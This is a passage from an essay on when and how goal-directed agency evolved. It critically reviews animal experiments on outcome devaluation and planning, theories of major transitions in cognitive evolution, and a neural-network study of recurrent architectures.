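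An experimenter can also change something that doesn't affect how much the animal wants the reward. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that learn to work for sugar water while hungry. Making them thirsty changes their behaviour only if they have previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty. Until then, they apparently don't know that it relieves thirst. A researcher who tested them without that experience would wrongly conclude that their behaviour didn't depend on what they wanted.

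Very young children can also fail these tests, though they presumably have goals. In 2008 Ulrike Klossek and colleagues taught children between one and four to touch pictures on a screen to start different cartoon clips, then showed them one clip repeatedly to bore them with it. Children over two then touched the picture for that clip less often, but the youngest children didn't. The youngest may have had trouble remembering which picture started which clip, or may not have been bored enough, and an animal that fails may do so for the same reasons.

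### Monkeys, apes and birds

Macaques pass a version of the test in which they choose between objects. In experiments from the 1990s, Elisabeth Murray and colleagues taught monkeys that some objects covered one food and other objects covered another. Monkeys that had just eaten their fill of one food mostly chose objects that covered the other. The objects might only have become signals of their foods, so the result is better evidence for the desire criterion than for the belief criterion.

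Most of the famous experiments on apes and birds test whether animals prepare for the future. These experiments often do not rule out simpler explanations, even though they sound more demanding than devaluation tests.

In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get food out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and offered each ape two suitable and six unsuitable tools. The ape had to leave the room for an hour, and could get the food when it returned only if it had taken a suitable tool and brought it back. The apes did this more often than chance would predict, and also succeeded when the delay was 14 hours. Mulcahy and Call suggested that the precursors of planning evolved before the great apes split up, about 14 million years ago.

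In a 2017 study, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to drop a stone into a box to release a treat. When the birds later chose from a tray of objects, without the box in sight, they usually took the stone and used it when the box returned 15 minutes later. They also saved tokens they could exchange for food. Their success rates were roughly 80%, and they often passed up a smaller immediate treat to take the stone.

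But the stone had already led to food many times and the other objects hadn't, so a raven might pick up the stone because it had come to like stones. Jonathan Redshaw and colleagues published a similar objection the same year. *What can associative learning do for planning?* then simulated the ape and raven experiments with a model in which an object gains value if it leads to something valuable. The simulated animals reproduced key patterns in both sets of results without imagining the future.

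This doesn't prove that the real animals learned in the same way. In one of Mulcahy and Call's control conditions, the apes got a reward for bringing back the right tool but had no apparatus to use it on, and they did worse. That counts slightly against the idea that the tool had simply become attractive. A devaluation test would be more informative. It would check whether ravens still take the stone when they no longer want the treat in the box, or after they have seen someone destroy the box.

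Jays come closer to passing such a test. *Testing two competing hypotheses* describes two experiments on California scrub-jays that Caroline Raby and colleagues published in 2007.

In the first experiment, each jay spent each of six mornings in one of two compartments. It always found breakfast in one and never in the other. On the sixth evening, for the only time in the experiment, it could store food in both compartments, and it stored more in the one without breakfast. In the second experiment, each compartment offered a different food in the mornings, and the jays preferred to store in each compartment the food that had been missing there.

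The jays had no chance to learn that storing food in a particular compartment would be rewarded, so ordinary reward learning doesn't explain the result. But they might follow a rule of storing more of a food wherever it has been scarce. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* compared this rule with planning in a related species, but the birds spread their food roughly evenly, which supported neither explanation.

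Also in 2007, Sérgio Correia and colleagues gave scrub-jays their fill of one food just before they stored food, and of a different food just before they recovered what they had stored. The jays soon began storing more of the food they were tired of, which was the one they would want later. This is close to the desire criterion, but with a future desire instead of a present one. However, *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* modelled 28 published jay experiments, including the planning ones, and found that learning from reward, combined with a good memory for what the bird stored and when, was enough to explain them.

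### Fish, reptiles and cephalopods

Most of the evidence on fish comes from a different kind of experiment, in which a reward unexpectedly gets worse. Rats slow down sharply when this happens, as if disappointed. Goldfish didn't seem to do this, so some researchers concluded that past rewards drive a fish's behaviour without any expectation of the next one.

In *Food or friends?*, Daggett, Brown and Brennan tested zebrafish for goal-directed action. The fish learned to swim toward either a blue or a green panel. For a correct choice, eight received food, nine saw a ten-second animation of a shoal, and eight received both. After ten days, the experimenters swapped the rewards of the first two groups. The fish switched from food to the shoal chose as accurately as before but took longer to respond. Daggett and colleagues conclude that zebrafish, like rats, represent their goals.

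The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. The fish experienced the new reward during the trials, so they could have learned to respond more slowly without expecting a particular reward. Fish also generally responded more slowly for the shoal than for food. Other zebrafish, trained to swim down a channel for food, kept the same speed when their reward got worse. A proper devaluation test would change the value of the food outside the task and then observe the fish's choices without giving them any food.

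No well-known experiment has run this test on a fish, a reptile or a cephalopod. The gap matters most for reptiles, since Tomasello uses lizards to represent an early stage in the evolution of agency. The anoles that removed lids for food behaved flexibly, but nobody checked whether they would still remove the lids for food that had made them ill.

Among cephalopods, cuttlefish have at least passed a test of whether an animal adjusts how much it eats to a later meal. In 2020 Pauline Billard and colleagues gave cuttlefish crabs during the day and shrimp, which they prefer, in the evening. The cuttlefish ate fewer crabs when the shrimp came every evening than when they came unpredictably. They may have expected the shrimp, or repeated experience of shrimp may have made crabs less attractive.

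### How a wasp became proof that insects are mindless

Insects have a reputation for mindless behaviour in this debate, largely because of the *Sphex* wasp that kept checking her burrow. Keijzer traces how the story spread. Most cognitive scientists took it from *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963) by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, who compared the wasp's routine to a computer's subroutines. Dennett quoted him in 1973 and kept discussing the wasp for 30 years. Douglas Hofstadter brought the story to a large audience in *Scientific American* in 1982, and coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

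Wooldridge probably got the story from *The Science of Life* (1931), a popular work by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The same paragraph of that book goes on to describe an American *Sphex* that stopped repeating herself. George and Elizabeth Peckham kept moving her grasshopper on three different days, and she dragged it straight in after four, four and seven repetitions. Wooldridge left this out. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check.

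In later experiments, results varied between wasp species. Baerends got up to 20 repetitions from one species of *Ammophila*, whereas Walter Teschner got only three or four from another. Teschner also noticed that some wasps go into the burrow to turn around, so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. For them, the seemingly pointless visit is part of pulling the prey in. One of his wasps, number 91, had dug her burrow on a steep slope, and her caterpillar slid away six times. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle, braked it with her legs while she turned, and got it in.

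Keijzer suggests two reasons why the story survived all this. It is useful both to people who think human minds are profoundly different from insect minds and to people who suspect that we are sphexish ourselves. It also plays on our habit of automatically sorting things into agents and non-agents, since the wasp seems to switch from agent to non-agent halfway through.

The wasp experiment wasn't a good test of goals, because it doesn't change how much the wasp wants the cricket or establish whether the visit is useful to her. The pigeon that returned to pecking each time it had learned to stop was arguably stuck in a worse loop, since pecking prevented it from getting the food, yet it didn't become a symbol of mindlessness in birds.

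### Insects and spiders in better experiments

Devaluation experiments on insects exist, but they test responses to signals. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* describes crickets that went without water for three days and then learned in four trials that a certain smell came with water. The next day, after drinking as much as they wanted, the crickets no longer preferred the smell, and controls showed that they could still move and smell normally. After extended training, however, they went on preferring it even when they weren't thirsty, the same change with training that Adams reported in rats.

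Honeybees also respond less to a smell that has signalled sugar if the sugar later comes with bitter quinine. *Toxic but Drank* describes a careful way to test this. One group of bees gets the unpleasant substance right after tasting sugar, and another group gets the two at unrelated times. If only the first group responds less to the smell, the bees must have connected the sugar with the unpleasant substance.

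These results suggest that insects have some expectation of what follows a signal, and that their response depends on how much they currently want that outcome. But the water and sugar arrived whatever the insect did, so the experiments don't test the belief criterion, which is whether the insect knows what its own actions achieve.

Bumblebees provide better evidence on that point. In a 2017 study by Loukola and colleagues, bees that had watched a trained bee move a ball usually moved a nearer ball instead, so they did more than copy the demonstration. They also learned more efficiently from watching another bee move the ball than from watching a hidden magnet move it.

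In a study published in *Science* in June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore, Loukola and colleagues gave bees no demonstration. According to the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, the bees first learned separately that a blue artificial flower held a reward and that a ball was harmless and could move. The experimenters then put the flower out of reach on the ceiling of a small arena. Many bees rolled the ball under the flower and climbed onto it. TBS Graduates' *Bumblebees demonstrate advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* reports that the success rate was 75% and that bees without the earlier experience failed.

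A bee that could see the flower might just push the ball toward it. To rule this out, the experimenters ran versions that kept the flower out of sight from when the bee started moving the ball until the ball was in place. The bees still succeeded (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2026), and the experimenters concluded that the actions were goal-directed.

This is impressive and hard to explain by trial and error, but there is still a simpler possibility. A bee might remember where the flower was, be drawn back to that spot, and keep hold of the ball because the ball interests it too. It would then end up under the flower with something to climb, without knowing that moving the ball brings the flower within reach. The experimenters also didn't change the value of the reward. If they paired the sugar with something bitter beforehand, a bee that moved the ball to get the sugar should leave the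 ball alone.

The detour-making spider *Portia* is a similar case. In 1997 Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson let spiders look from a raised platform at prey that they could reach by only one of two routes. To reach it, they had to climb down, losing sight of the prey, and sometimes walk past the start of the wrong route. They usually chose the right one. The rule of thumb about horizontal lines can explain how they picked a direction while looking, but they then had to remember it.

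Jackson and Fiona Cross later found signs that *Portia* also remembers what it is heading for. In experiments published in 2017, they changed the number of prey while the spider was on its detour and couldn't see them. Spiders that arrived to find a different number were less likely to attack. That suggests the spiders had some expectation of what they would find, but it doesn't show that their route depends on how much they want the prey.

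### What the results add up to

In the table, "failed" means that animals took a relevant test and didn't change their behaviour as the criterion requires. "Not tested" means that no well-known experiment has applied either criterion to a learned action. "Partly tested" covers everything in between.

| Lineage | Test | Result | Strongest simpler explanation | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | Devaluation and contingency degradation | They work less for food they no longer want, and less when the food also comes free. | The lever merely reminds them of food, though the pole experiment counts against this. | Passed both |
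| Macaques | Choice between objects after eating one food | They choose objects that cover the other food. | The objects are signals of the foods. | Passed on desire; belief partly tested |
| Children under two | Devaluation of cartoon clips | They keep choosing the boring clip. | Poor memory or too little boredom could explain the failure. | Failed |
| Bonobos and orangutans | Saving a tool for 1 or 14 hours | They save suitable tools more often than chance predicts. | Earlier rewards made the tool attractive. | Partly tested |
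| Chicks and pigeons | Food that approaching or pecking drives away | They keep approaching or return to pecking. | Inherited responses to food may be unusually hard to suppress. | Failed on belief |
| Scrub-jays | Storing food for the next morning or a later appetite | They store what they will lack or want. | They follow a rule about scarce food, or learn from reward with a good memory. | Partly tested |
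| Ravens | Saving a tool or token | They succeed about 80% of the time. | Earlier rewards made the object attractive. | Partly tested |
| Zebrafish | Swapping food for the sight of a shoal | They respond more slowly. | They learn from the new reward during the test. | Partly tested |
| Lizards and other reptiles | None of the standard tests | No result | Does not apply | Not tested |
| Crickets and honeybees | Devaluing what a smell signals | They respond less to the smell. | The response needs no knowledge of what an action does. | Desire partly tested; belief not tested |
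| Bumblebees | Moving a ball to reach a flower | Most succeed without training on the solution. | They return to a remembered place and bring the ball along. | Belief partly tested; desire not tested |
| *Portia* spiders | Choosing a detour | They usually choose the route that leads to prey. | They follow a visual rule and remember a direction. | Belief partly tested; desire not tested |
| Digger wasps | Moving the prey during the visit | Some repeat the visit and others stop. | A chain of responses with some room for learning | Not tested |
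| Octopuses and cuttlefish | Eating less before a preferred meal (cuttlefish only) | They eat fewer crabs when shrimp come reliably. | Frequent shrimp make crabs less attractive. | Not tested |

Only rats clearly pass on both criteria, partly because psychologists have spent decades designing tests for them. The failures don't match any simple ranking of animals. Small children fail a test that rats pass, and chicks fail a test of whether they know what approaching achieves, although another bird, the scrub-jay, does remarkable things with stored food.

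These results limit how late goal-directed action can have evolved. Rats and macaques last shared an ancestor roughly 90 million years ago, when about 97% of life's history had passed. If they inherited goal-directed action from that ancestor, it is at least that old. If the jays' abilities are of the same kind and have the same origin, the date moves back to about 320 million years ago, when 91% of life's history had passed. Including the bumblebees would move it back to more than 550 million years ago, when about 84% had passed. But each lineage could have evolved the ability separately, in which case the older dates don't follow.

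The results from rats fit Tomasello's proposal that early mammals were the first to compare the outcomes of their actions, but they would also fit a much earlier origin. Nobody has yet given a devaluation test to digger wasps, which for a century looked like the best example of clever animals without goals.

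## What would make the arrival of agency a major transition?

Experiments on living animals can show that rats act for goals, but not whether the ancestors of rats gained this ability in a distinct step. Biologists call a few especially important steps in evolution "major transitions", a term John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry popularised in their book *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). Other researchers have since applied the idea to brains and behaviour. In the sense relevant to agency, a major transition is a structural change that alters what a lineage's descendants can evolve.

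The origin of chromosomes is one of the original examples of a major transition. The first genes were probably separate molecules that copied themselves inside simple cells, and when a cell divided, each copy could end up in either half. Suppose a cell needs ten different genes and has four copies of each when it divides. If each copy goes to a random half, a given daughter cell has a (1/2)^4 = 1/16 chance of missing any particular gene, and a 1 − (15/16)^10 ≈ 48% chance of missing at least one. If the cell instead has four identical chromosomes, each carrying all ten genes, a daughter cell lacks a gene only if it receives no chromosome, which happens about 6% of the time.

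Cells with chromosomes therefore had an immediate advantage. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, describe how organisms with chromosomes could, much later, evolve gene networks and more elaborate ways of developing. Chromosomes thus increased evolvability, the range of new traits that a lineage can readily evolve. This can't be why chromosomes spread, because selection doesn't favour a trait for what it will allow millions of years later.

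Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, explains that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry used two criteria for their original list of eight major transitions. Some of the transitions combined independent units into a larger individual, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms. Others changed how organisms store and pass on information, as the origin of language did. Saberi, like several other philosophers, would limit the term to the origin of new individuals, because those events have enough in common that understanding one helps to explain the rest. By this strict standard, no change inside an animal's brain is a major evolutionary transition. Saberi thinks cognition can still have major transitions, but as a separate category.

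### Why isn't a striking new ability enough?

Most proposals about major transitions in cognition pick out a new ability. In Dennett's tower, for example, one step is from learning by reward to testing actions in an inner model. Barron and colleagues accept that such abilities are important, but they see a dilemma in calling them major transitions. If a new ability was useful straight away, ordinary natural selection explains it and there is no need for a special category. If it mattered mainly for what it made possible in distant descendants, those benefits can't explain why it evolved. Language illustrates the second problem, because it is very useful once everybody has it, but the first speaker would have had nobody to talk to.

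To show that agency was a major transition, one would have to show that it changed what could evolve afterwards. Showing that it was useful would not be enough. Planning may have helped animals escape from predators, but so did longer legs, which were not a major transition. Suppose one lineage of fish can act for goals and a related lineage has only habits and instincts. If the first lineage merely catches more food, its agency is a useful adaptation. If its descendants can readily evolve tool use and teaching, and the other lineage's descendants can't, the case for a major transition is much stronger.

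Barron and colleagues also worry that researchers choose transitions because they led to human beings. The same bias could affect the study of agency, since people are especially interested in the kinds of agency they have.

### Transitions in learning

The Israeli biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka define cognition by learning. Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition*, recognise five major transitions among animals with neurons:

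1. The first animals with neurons learn to ignore harmless stimuli or to respond more strongly to important ones.
2. Animals with a central nervous system learn simple associations between stimuli and responses.
3. Some animals become capable of unlimited associative learning.
4. Some of these animals become able to imagine things.
5. Humans learn through symbols and culture.

The third transition has the most to do with goal-directed action. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, define unlimited associative learning by five features, which a foraging bee can illustrate:

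- The bee can learn about a combination, such as a blue flower with a certain smell, and not just about the colour or the smell.
- It can learn about a pattern that is new to it and triggers no inborn response.
- Once the flower has come to signal nectar, something else, such as a nearby rock, can come to signal the flower.
- The bee can connect a signal with a reward that arrives after the signal has gone.
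- If the nectar turns bitter, the bee quickly changes its response to the flower.

The learning is unlimited only in the sense that the possible combinations far outnumber those an animal could learn in its life. Twenty yes-or-no features can be combined in about a million ways, and a worker bee that lives for six weeks has only about 60,000 minutes to learn them.

Birch and colleagues give outcome devaluation as an example of the fifth feature, but the feature is less closely linked to the experiments on goal-directed action than this example suggests. An animal could have something like the fifth feature, as the crickets in the devaluation experiment did, and still fail the belief criterion.

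Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture from their review of the experiments that all the features are present in most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honeybees and fruit flies), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. This suggests three separate origins, the earliest in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. But experimenters have mostly tested the features one at a time. Birch and colleagues predict that the features will tend to occur together, so that finding one in a species makes the others more likely. If the features are instead scattered across species, the third transition will look more like several smaller changes.

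Ginsburg and Jablonka mainly want to explain consciousness. They propose unlimited associative learning as a marker, so that any animal capable of it is already conscious. A commentary, *Learning and the biology of consciousness*, suggests that this learning may have a more limited role. Birch and colleagues include agency among eight features that the learning requires, since an animal has to select actions before it can learn about them. *Learning and the Evolution of Conscious Agents* connects the same transition with changes in values and goals. However, a marker gives only a latest possible date. If unlimited associative learning requires some basic agency, that agency is at least as old as the learning and could be much older.

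Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, go further and call this learning the "driver" of the transition. That seems to run into the dilemma about later benefits, because if the necessary brain structures evolved long before the learning, the learning can't explain why they evolved. Saberi thinks this depends on how soon the benefits arrived. If a slightly more flexible brain let an animal learn slightly more complicated associations, each improvement could have helped at once, and later mutations could have made it more reliable. Learning could then have driven the change. The change would also have been gradual, which fits Ginsburg and Jablonka's remark that there are "always grey areas" around transitions.

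### Five ways to route information through a nervous system

Barron and colleagues define transitions by structure instead of by ability. They compare computational architectures, meaning the operations, representations, memory and routes of control available to a nervous system. The routes matter most to them. In the nematode *C. elegans*, signals run mainly one way, from the senses through the brain to the muscles, although some connections run backward. In a fruit fly, signals circulate in loops, so the results of later processing affect earlier stages. Barron and colleagues identify five architectures:

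| Architecture | Example animals | Route of control | Examples of what it made evolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | Hydras, jellyfish, corals | Local links between sensing and moving parts, with no brain | Separate networks for different movements; simple learning |
| Centralized | Flatworms, nematodes | Mainly one way, from the senses through a brain to the body | Coordination of complex bodies with limbs; learning that combines several senses |
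| Recurrent | Insects | Loops that return signals to earlier stages | Working memory; learning about events separated in time; simple predictions of what an action will do |
| Laminated | Vertebrates, cephalopods | Several looping systems that run in parallel and affect one another | More detailed prediction over short and long periods; new uses for existing circuits |
| Reflective | Humans | The brain represents its own routes of control and can change them | Learning better procedures for solving problems; efficient use of symbolic language |

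A change in neural architecture can make new traits more likely to evolve. A hydra, for example, has three separate networks of neurons. One makes its body narrower, one pulls it into a tight ball and one stretches it out in response to light. Such specialised networks were unlikely to evolve in an animal that relied entirely on drifting chemicals to carry signals, but once a basic nerve net existed, parts of it could take on different jobs. In laminated brains, several pathways contribute to the same task, so one of them can acquire a new function without the animal losing the old one.

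Reflection, roughly as Barron and colleagues understand it, involves changing one's procedure as well as one's answer. For example, someone who keeps losing their place in a long calculation can decide to write down each step.

They think each transition happened mainly because it let animals do the same things more efficiently. Chemicals spread slowly through a large body, so a nerve net coordinates it faster. A central brain then needs fewer connections. Linking ten parts directly to one another takes 45 connections (10 × 9 / 2), and an eleventh part adds ten more. Linking each part to a central hub takes only ten, and an eleventh part adds one. But damage to the hub can disable the whole animal.

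Loops let a brain do the same processing with fewer neurons. If recognising a pattern takes five rounds of the same processing, a brain without loops needs five layers of neurons in a row, while a brain with a loop can send the signals through one layer five times, although that layer can't start on anything else until it has finished. Circulating signals can also outlast whatever caused them, which gives the animal the beginnings of working memory. On this account, loops spread because they saved energy, and memory was a side effect that later generations could build on.

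This is how Barron and colleagues avoid explaining a change by its later benefits. Just after a transition, a lineage might do what it did before, only with fewer resources. They offer this as an account of how the transitions could have happened, since brains don't fossilise. But they work out the savings only for the first three architectures. They mention that a laminated brain can use one representation for several purposes and that a reflective brain can carry out complex tasks more efficiently, but they don't compare the resources these brains need with those a simpler brain would need. These two architectures have the most to do with planning, so the efficiency argument is least developed for the stronger forms of agency.

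Barron and colleagues conclude that major transitions "do not need to be sudden, or inevitable, or dramatic". Brains in which signals travel mostly one way could evolve into brains in which they travel mostly in loops by gaining a few feedback connections at a time over millions of years. Behaviour might hardly change meanwhile, and new abilities might evolve long afterwards. Proving that agency depended on a major transition therefore wouldn't prove that it arrived in a leap. Agency could also have arrived in a distinct step without changing what the descendants of the first agents could evolve, in which case it would be a leap but not a major transition.

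Barron and colleagues expect transitions to be hard to reverse, because descendants come to rely on abilities that the older structure can't support. But this is only a tendency. Birch and colleagues note that penis worms, a group of burrowing marine animals, seem to have lost their brains. A nematode can also survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal, so a simpler nervous system isn't necessarily worse.

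### Where could each strength of agency begin?

Barron and colleagues don't present a theory of agency, so any match between their architectures and the different strengths of agency is an inference. If single cells have minimal agency, it came before all five architectures. Nerve nets could help a large body act as a unit, but they didn't create the first minimal agents.

Goal-directed action most plausibly becomes possible with the recurrent architecture. To learn that pressing a lever brings a pellet two seconds later, an animal has to keep some trace of the press until the pellet arrives, and recurrent loops can hold that trace. According to Barron and colleagues, loops also let an insect use a copy of its own motor commands to cancel out the sensory effects of moving. An animal that couldn't tell these effects from outside events would find it hard to learn what its actions cause. But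 the boundary isn't sharp. *E. coli* has a chemical memory of a few seconds, so a worm might also bridge a short gap without loops. Loops also don't guarantee goal-directed action, and no insect has yet been shown to meet both of Dickinson's criteria.

Simple planning might also begin with recurrent brains, since Barron and colleagues credit insects with a basic ability to model the results of their actions. Comparing several long sequences of actions probably requires more than a recurrent brain, and the parallel systems of a laminated brain seem better suited to it. Reflection fits the very strong kind of agency in which people keep to a goal for years and revise their methods. Barron and colleagues assign reflection to humans, but great apes also recheck their decisions when they see contrary evidence. Either apes have some reflection too, or they recheck decisions in a simpler way.

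This sequence gives some support to the late-arrival claim if agency means elaborate planning. Barron and colleagues think each architecture builds on earlier ones, so the ancestors of vertebrates would have had loops, and whatever complex behaviour loops allow, before they had laminated brains. The support is much weaker if agency means goal-directed action, because the same loops could have made possible both goal-directed action and much of the complex behaviour that supposedly came before it. An ability may also have evolved much later than the architecture it depends on, so the architecture's date is only the earliest likely date for the ability.

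### Do loops make a qualitative difference?

Barron, Halina and Klein later helped test part of their proposal on artificial neural networks, computer programs that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units. In *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition* (2025), Voudouris, Barron and colleagues trained networks to judge whether strings of letters obeyed a grammar, a set of rules. Computer scientists can rank grammars by the kind of machine needed to check them, so they are useful for comparing network designs.

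For each of seven types of grammar, the researchers generated 500 correct and 500 incorrect strings of 12 letters, using a six-letter alphabet. The networks trained on 800 strings and then classified the other 200. (The paper's methods section gives a 70/30 split instead.) One of the harder grammars requires an even number of repeats, so it accepts *abababababab*, in which *ab* appears six times, but rejects *abcdabcdabcd*, in which *abcd* appears three times.

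The networks had 32 to 512 neurons in up to three layers. A feed-forward network reads the whole string at once. A recurrent network reads the string through a moving window of 1 to 12 letters and carries information from each step to the next. A gated recurrent network also has two gates that control how much this earlier information affects the next step, which makes it easier to train. The table gives the percentage of test strings that each design classified correctly, as estimated by a statistical model that adjusts for network size and other differences.

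| Grammar, from simplest to most complex | Feed-forward | Plain recurrent | Gated recurrent | Gated minus feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only certain short sequences may appear | 96.49 | 95.52 | 97.81 | +1.32 |
| Certain sequences must appear | 91.20 | 88.12 | 93.20 | +2.00 |
| They must appear, but not too often | 92.53 | 89.16 | 93.74 | +1.21 |
| They must also appear in a set order | 92.72 | 90.33 | 93.38 | +0.66 |
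| A sequence must repeat a multiple of two or three times | 86.83 | 87.11 | 89.63 | +2.80 |
| The two halves of the string must match in a set way | 92.53 | 91.59 | 95.46 | +2.93 |
| The three thirds of the string must match in a set way | 92.77 | 93.23 | 96.50 | +3.73 |

Gated networks beat feed-forward networks on every grammar, by 1.32 percentage points on the simplest and 3.73 on the most complex. The gain was smallest on the fourth grammar, so it didn't rise steadily with complexity. Plain recurrent networks did worse than feed-forward networks on five of the seven grammars. (The paper prints minus signs for the other two as well, but its percentages show a slight advantage for the recurrent networks.) In this experiment, loops helped consistently only when the network also had gates.

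Voudouris and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a qualitative change, but gains of this size don't establish one. Guessing would score 50%, and feed-forward networks already scored nearly 93% on the most complex grammar. The gain looks larger when measured by errors, which the gated networks cut by about half on that grammar, from 7.23% to 3.50%. But they also cut errors by 38% on the simplest grammar, a bigger reduction than on four of the six harder ones. So it isn't clear that loops become much more valuable as the rules get harder.

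A bigger problem is that all the strings were 12 letters long. The ranking of grammars assumes strings of any length, which can require a machine to remember more and more. With a fixed length, networks can use shortcuts. Voudouris and colleagues explain that when a grammar requires two halves to match, a network can compare the first and last letters of each seven-letter stretch. Recurrent networks did best on these grammars with a seven-letter window, which suggests that they benefited from seeing the right letters together and didn't have to remember them for long. A better test would train networks on short strings and then give them longer ones. If feed-forward networks fell to guessing while recurrent networks stayed accurate, that would be much stronger evidence of a qualitative change.

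Voudouris and colleagues also describe recurrent networks' ability to take in a string piece by piece as a qualitative expansion. That is true, but it follows from how the researchers designed the networks and isn't a finding of the experiment.

Plain recurrence did poorly in these networks. If the first loops also made learning less reliable in early brains, selection might have opposed them until some other change, similar to the gates, made them useful. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to a barrier between the two sides of a transition. Such a barrier would be a reason to expect a jump, or at least a detour, instead of steady improvement. But brains don't learn by the same procedure as these networks, and nothing in the experiment evolved. The researchers also didn't test whether loops save energy, which they could have done by comparing the smallest network of each type that reached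 a given accuracy.

Lamination gave no general advantage. To imitate it, the researchers split the middle layers of a network into two separate channels. This improved accuracy by 0.08 points in feed-forward networks but lowered it by 0.86 in plain recurrent networks and 0.07 in gated ones. It also slightly worsened performance on the three hardest grammars. However, the channels came together only in the final layer, whereas the parallel systems in a laminated brain affect one another throughout. The result suggests that more complicated wiring isn't automatically better, but it is only weak evidence about vertebrates.

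### What should major transitions have in common?

A list of major transitions should be more than a collection of impressive events, and Saberi sets two requirements for it. The items should share a definition, so that learning about one helps us understand the others. The explanation for them should also be "fine-grained", meaning that it identifies the specific processes that produced them. Saying that they helped organisms survive or reproduce is not enough, because that is true of every adaptation.

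Saberi thinks both sequences meet these requirements and complement each other. Barron and colleagues describe changes in the structure of nervous systems, and Ginsburg and Jablonka describe the kinds of learning those structures support. Better learning could in turn affect which structures provide a net benefit.

The second requirement may be harder to meet than Saberi suggests. Saberi first gives energy efficiency as an example of a general principle that explains ordinary evolutionary changes, but later accepts it as the specific explanation that Barron and colleagues need. Saberi also notes that what counts as efficient depends on how an animal lives. Comparing a central hub with direct connections is more informative than a general appeal to efficiency, because it predicts that a hub saves more as the number of parts grows.

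An account of agency as a major transition would have to be similarly specific. One would have to identify the structural change that made goals possible, explain what that change improved at the time, and show how it altered what could evolve later. Showing only that animals with goals did better would not be enough. Loops are the best candidate so far for the structural change behind goal-directed action, but the step from loops to goals is still a conjecture.

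### Bodies that coordinate without neurons

Barron and colleagues start their sequence with nerve nets, but a multicellular body needs some coordination before it has any neurons. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, calls this earlier step "transition zero". At this stage the cells adjust to signals from one another, and none specialises in coordination. Choanoflagellates, the closest living relatives of animals, can form colonies whose cells change shape together, which alters the flow of water that brings them bacteria. Sponges contract their whole bodies in a slow "sneeze". Placozoans, tiny flat animals without neurons, arch over their food to form a temporary pocket and digest it there.

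In the next stage, some cells specialise in coordination, as neurons do. Later these cells form larger structures such as brains. These two stages roughly match Barron and colleagues' decentralized and centralized architectures. However, Barron and colleagues use a flatworm to illustrate a centralized nervous system, whereas Nejad Kourki includes flatworms among animals whose nervous systems have little integration. This suggests that centralization comes in degrees, which makes it harder to identify a single step at which it arrived.

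Nejad Kourki writes about coordination partly to avoid deciding what counts as cognition, and doesn't claim that sponges are agents. But if single cells have minimal agency, transition zero may have produced a new agent made of older ones. Each cell in a choanoflagellate colony still eats for itself, while the colony regulates the water that brings the food. Animal cells eventually came to depend on the body and could no longer reproduce independently. That change was part of the origin of multicellular organisms, which is a major transition even on Saberi's strict definition. Planning, by contrast, changed what some animals could do but didn't create a new kind of individual.

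## What evidence could tell a leap from gradual change?

Even if looping connections made goals possible, we still wouldn't know how abruptly agency arrived. We can learn more by comparing what many species can do. Goal-directed action and planning are the relevant kinds of agency here because experimenters can test animals for them.

Suppose researchers gave hundreds of species five tests, which measured whether an animal stops working for food it no longer wants, notices when its action stops making a difference, moves away from food in order to reach it, compares options before acting, and prepares for a later need. If agency arrived in a leap, most species should pass nearly all of these tests or nearly none, and damage to one brain structure should impair all five abilities, because they would share a cause. If agency arrived gradually, species should have different combinations of the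 abilities, with some passing two tests and others a different three. Scores on each test should also range from poor to excellent without a gap.

The two sets of predictions overlap. A gradual improvement in something all five abilities need, such as memory, would raise them together, so evidence for a leap would have to include a gap in the scores as well as a correlation between abilities. A leap could also leave a patchy pattern if it happened long ago and some lineages later lost the abilities they had no use for.

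The rat study in *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways* hints that the abilities have partly separate causes. The experimenters temporarily silenced neurons that connect the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, with part of the prefrontal cortex. Silencing the connections in either direction made the rats worse at taking account of a food's current value, but only silencing the neurons running from the thalamus to the cortex impaired their response to a change in what their actions caused.

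### Slopes that look like steps, and steps that look like slopes

A small, steady improvement can produce a sudden change in results. Suppose a plan works only if all ten of its steps go right, and an animal gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The animal completes the plan with probability *p*^10, which is about 11% when *p* is 0.80, 35% when it is 0.90, 60% when it is 0.95 and 90% when it is 0.99.

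From the first of these figures to the last, the animal became about a quarter more reliable at each step and more than eight times as likely to finish. If a researcher tested only the whole plan, and credited a species with planning when it succeeded at least half the time, a species with a reliability of 0.90 at each step would fail and one with 0.95 would pass. The jump in what the animal achieves would be real, and natural selection might well respond to it, but nothing new would have appeared in how the animal controls its behaviour. Researchers disagree about abrupt jumps in AI systems' scores for similar reasons.

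Averaging can hide a real step. If every animal either has an ability or lacks it, and 20% of animals have it in one species, 50% in another and 80% in a third, the species averages rise smoothly even though no animal has the ability partially. Averaging over tasks can also hide a step. If only two of ten tasks require the ability, a species that goes from always failing those two to always passing them raises its average by 20 percentage points, and differences in eyesight or patience could easily change it by as much. And if twenty lineages each gained the ability in a single step, but at different times, their average would climb gradually.

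Researchers could reduce both problems by scoring each step of a task separately and reporting results for individual animals. Most studies comparing many species have done neither.

### Self-control in 36 species

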